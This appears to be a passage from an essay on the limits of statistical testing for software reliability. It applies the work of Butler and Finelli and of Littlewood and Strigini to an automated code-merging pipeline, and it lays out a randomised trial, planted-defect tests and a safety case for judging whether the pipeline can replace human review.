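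Butler and Finelli (1993) at NASA reached the same conclusion by a different method in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. At that rate, seeing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy of the system running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

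Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to test whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from the way a program's failure rate falls as they remove bugs. Finding the last bug needed before the extrapolation predicted the required reliability would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault hardly matters on one machine, but across 100,000 servers it would appear about every 18 days.

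A good development method doesn't remove the difficulty. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put its chance of succeeding next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a team whose last ten model upgrades all succeeded, the chance that the next one fails would still be 1 in 12. Combining this record with clean tests raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

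These results limit what anyone can know about a program's reliability before it enters service. They don't show that the program is unreliable, and they apply equally to code that people have reviewed, so they don't show whether a pipeline is worse than a reviewer. However, when a pipeline changes a program every day, the program keeps losing part of the service record that an unchanged program can slowly build up.

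Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. The decision logic of a protective relay might qualify if engineers can test it apart from the hardware. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but noted that the main doubt is then whether the test equipment and oracle are correct.

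Another solution is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s did not let anyone assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Plants that needed more protection had to add a separate safety system.

### What prior evidence and proof add

Clean testing counts for more if engineers already have good reason to trust a program. That trust is hard to justify, so researchers have developed calculations that use only the beliefs an assessor can defend and the worst case for everything else. In Salako and Muhammad's example, this caution raises the number of clean runs required from 4,602 to about 46,900.

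Evidence that a program may have no faults at all justifies much more confidence. If an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no faults, Salako and Muhammad's formula implies that after any period without failure, the assessor can be at least 97% sure that the program will run for the same period again without failure, compared with 50% for the observer with no prior knowledge. A single failure invalidates this argument because it shows that the program has a fault.

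A formal proof is the most obvious support for such a belief, but it covers only what the specification states. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without that record, the 90% is a judgement, and a team that proves one routine can't apply that 90% to the million lines of code around it.

Assessors can also ask for less confidence at the start. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that a new type of aircraft needs to be trusted only for its first six months, when few are flying. Those months then supply evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that applies the same idea to self-driving cars. An operator could likewise raise a pipeline's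 daily merge limit as its safety record grows, provided each stage lasts long enough for slow defects to appear.

### A trial that could settle the comparison

A trial should begin with the pipeline recording its decisions but merging nothing. If human reviewers find no serious defect in 30,000 changes that the pipeline approved, at most about 1 in 10,000 approved changes contains a serious defect of the kind those reviewers catch.

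The team would also plant known defects, because waiting for real failures takes too long. Engineers who didn't build the pipeline could model the defects on past outages and give them to both the pipeline and the human reviewers. A separate lock would keep the defects out of the shared code. If the pipeline catches all 300 defects in a varied set, the upper limit on the share it misses is 1%. That limit applies only to defects like the planted ones, and 300 versions of the same mistake would provide little more evidence than one.

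Next, the team sends a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and lets the pipeline decide on the rest. Related changes should go to the same group, because they are likely to succeed or fail together. The team follows every change for the same period, perhaps a year, and the engineers who trace incidents to changes shouldn't know which group a change was in. They record the number of incidents and the cost of each. To measure how skipping review affects authors' care and engineers' understanding, the team needs a separate comparison between whole teams.

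The number of changes needed depends on *p*, the incident rate under human review. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p* + 2*p*)/*p*² ≈ 23.5/*p*

changes. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The sum *p* + 2*p* reflects the random variation in the two groups' incident counts, and *p*² is the square of the difference between their rates. At 1 incident in 10,000 changes, each group needs 235,000 changes. The trial would then expect about 24 incidents in the human group and 47 in the automated group if the rate had doubled.

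| Incident rate under human review | Changes needed in both groups | Time at 10,000 a day | Time at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 5 days | 15 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 470,000 | 47 days | 13 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 15 months | 129 years |

These times exclude the follow-up and assume that each change succeeds or fails independently. If changes came in batches of ten that always succeeded or failed together, the trial could need ten times as many changes. The pipeline would also have to use the same model throughout the trial. Therefore, only the largest companies could run such a trial alone, though several banks with similar software could pool their results.

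If the pipeline doubled the incident rate, the trial would cause about 23 extra incidents before the increase could be detected. The trial should therefore include only changes whose worst failure is limited and reversible.

The team also must set its stopping rules before it sees any results. If it checks five times during the trial and stops whenever the difference passes the usual 5% test, the risk of a false alarm rises to about 14%. Standard methods correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. A separate rule should halt automatic merging after any incident above a stated cost until someone outside the team has investigated it. The team should agree not to extend the trial just because the result is disappointing.

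No trial of this kind could detect a doubling in the rate of the invented platform's worst failure, from 1 in 20 million changes to 1 in 10 million, because that would take 940 million changes.

### Safety cases

The argument about the worst failures has to combine planted defects, proofs, limits on damage and the trial's results. Engineers in nuclear power and air traffic control make such arguments in a safety case, a document in which they state a claim about one system in one setting, divide it into smaller claims and give the evidence for each. A regulator or independent assessor then looks for gaps.

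Many software standards instead list good practices to follow. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still didn't agree on what following its practices showed about a system's reliability. A safety case has to explain why its evidence supports its claim.

For a pipeline, the main claim might be that merging certain kinds of change to a certain component without human review causes no more expected harm than merging them with the review they now receive. That claim would depend on at least six smaller ones.

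| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Only eligible changes reach the pipeline | Audits of random samples | A security change labelled low-risk |
| The pipeline misses no more serious harm than reviewers do | Planted defects and the randomised trial | Reviewers catch costly defects that it misses |
| A missed defect does limited damage | Rollback and isolation drills | A failure that spreads between regions or can't be undone |
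| No single person or outsider can control a merge | Attacks by hired testers | A hostile test change gets through |
| Engineers can repair the component without AI | Timed repair drills | Too few engineers can find a planted fault |
| The evidence still applies | Records of the model, prompts and code tested | A new model or a new kind of change |

The whole case can be doubtful even when each claim looks secure. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the six claims and the doubts are independent, the chance that all six are true is about 74%. The case should therefore state a level of confidence in each claim and identify the one whose failure would do the most damage.

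People writing a safety case can also start from the conclusion they want. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.
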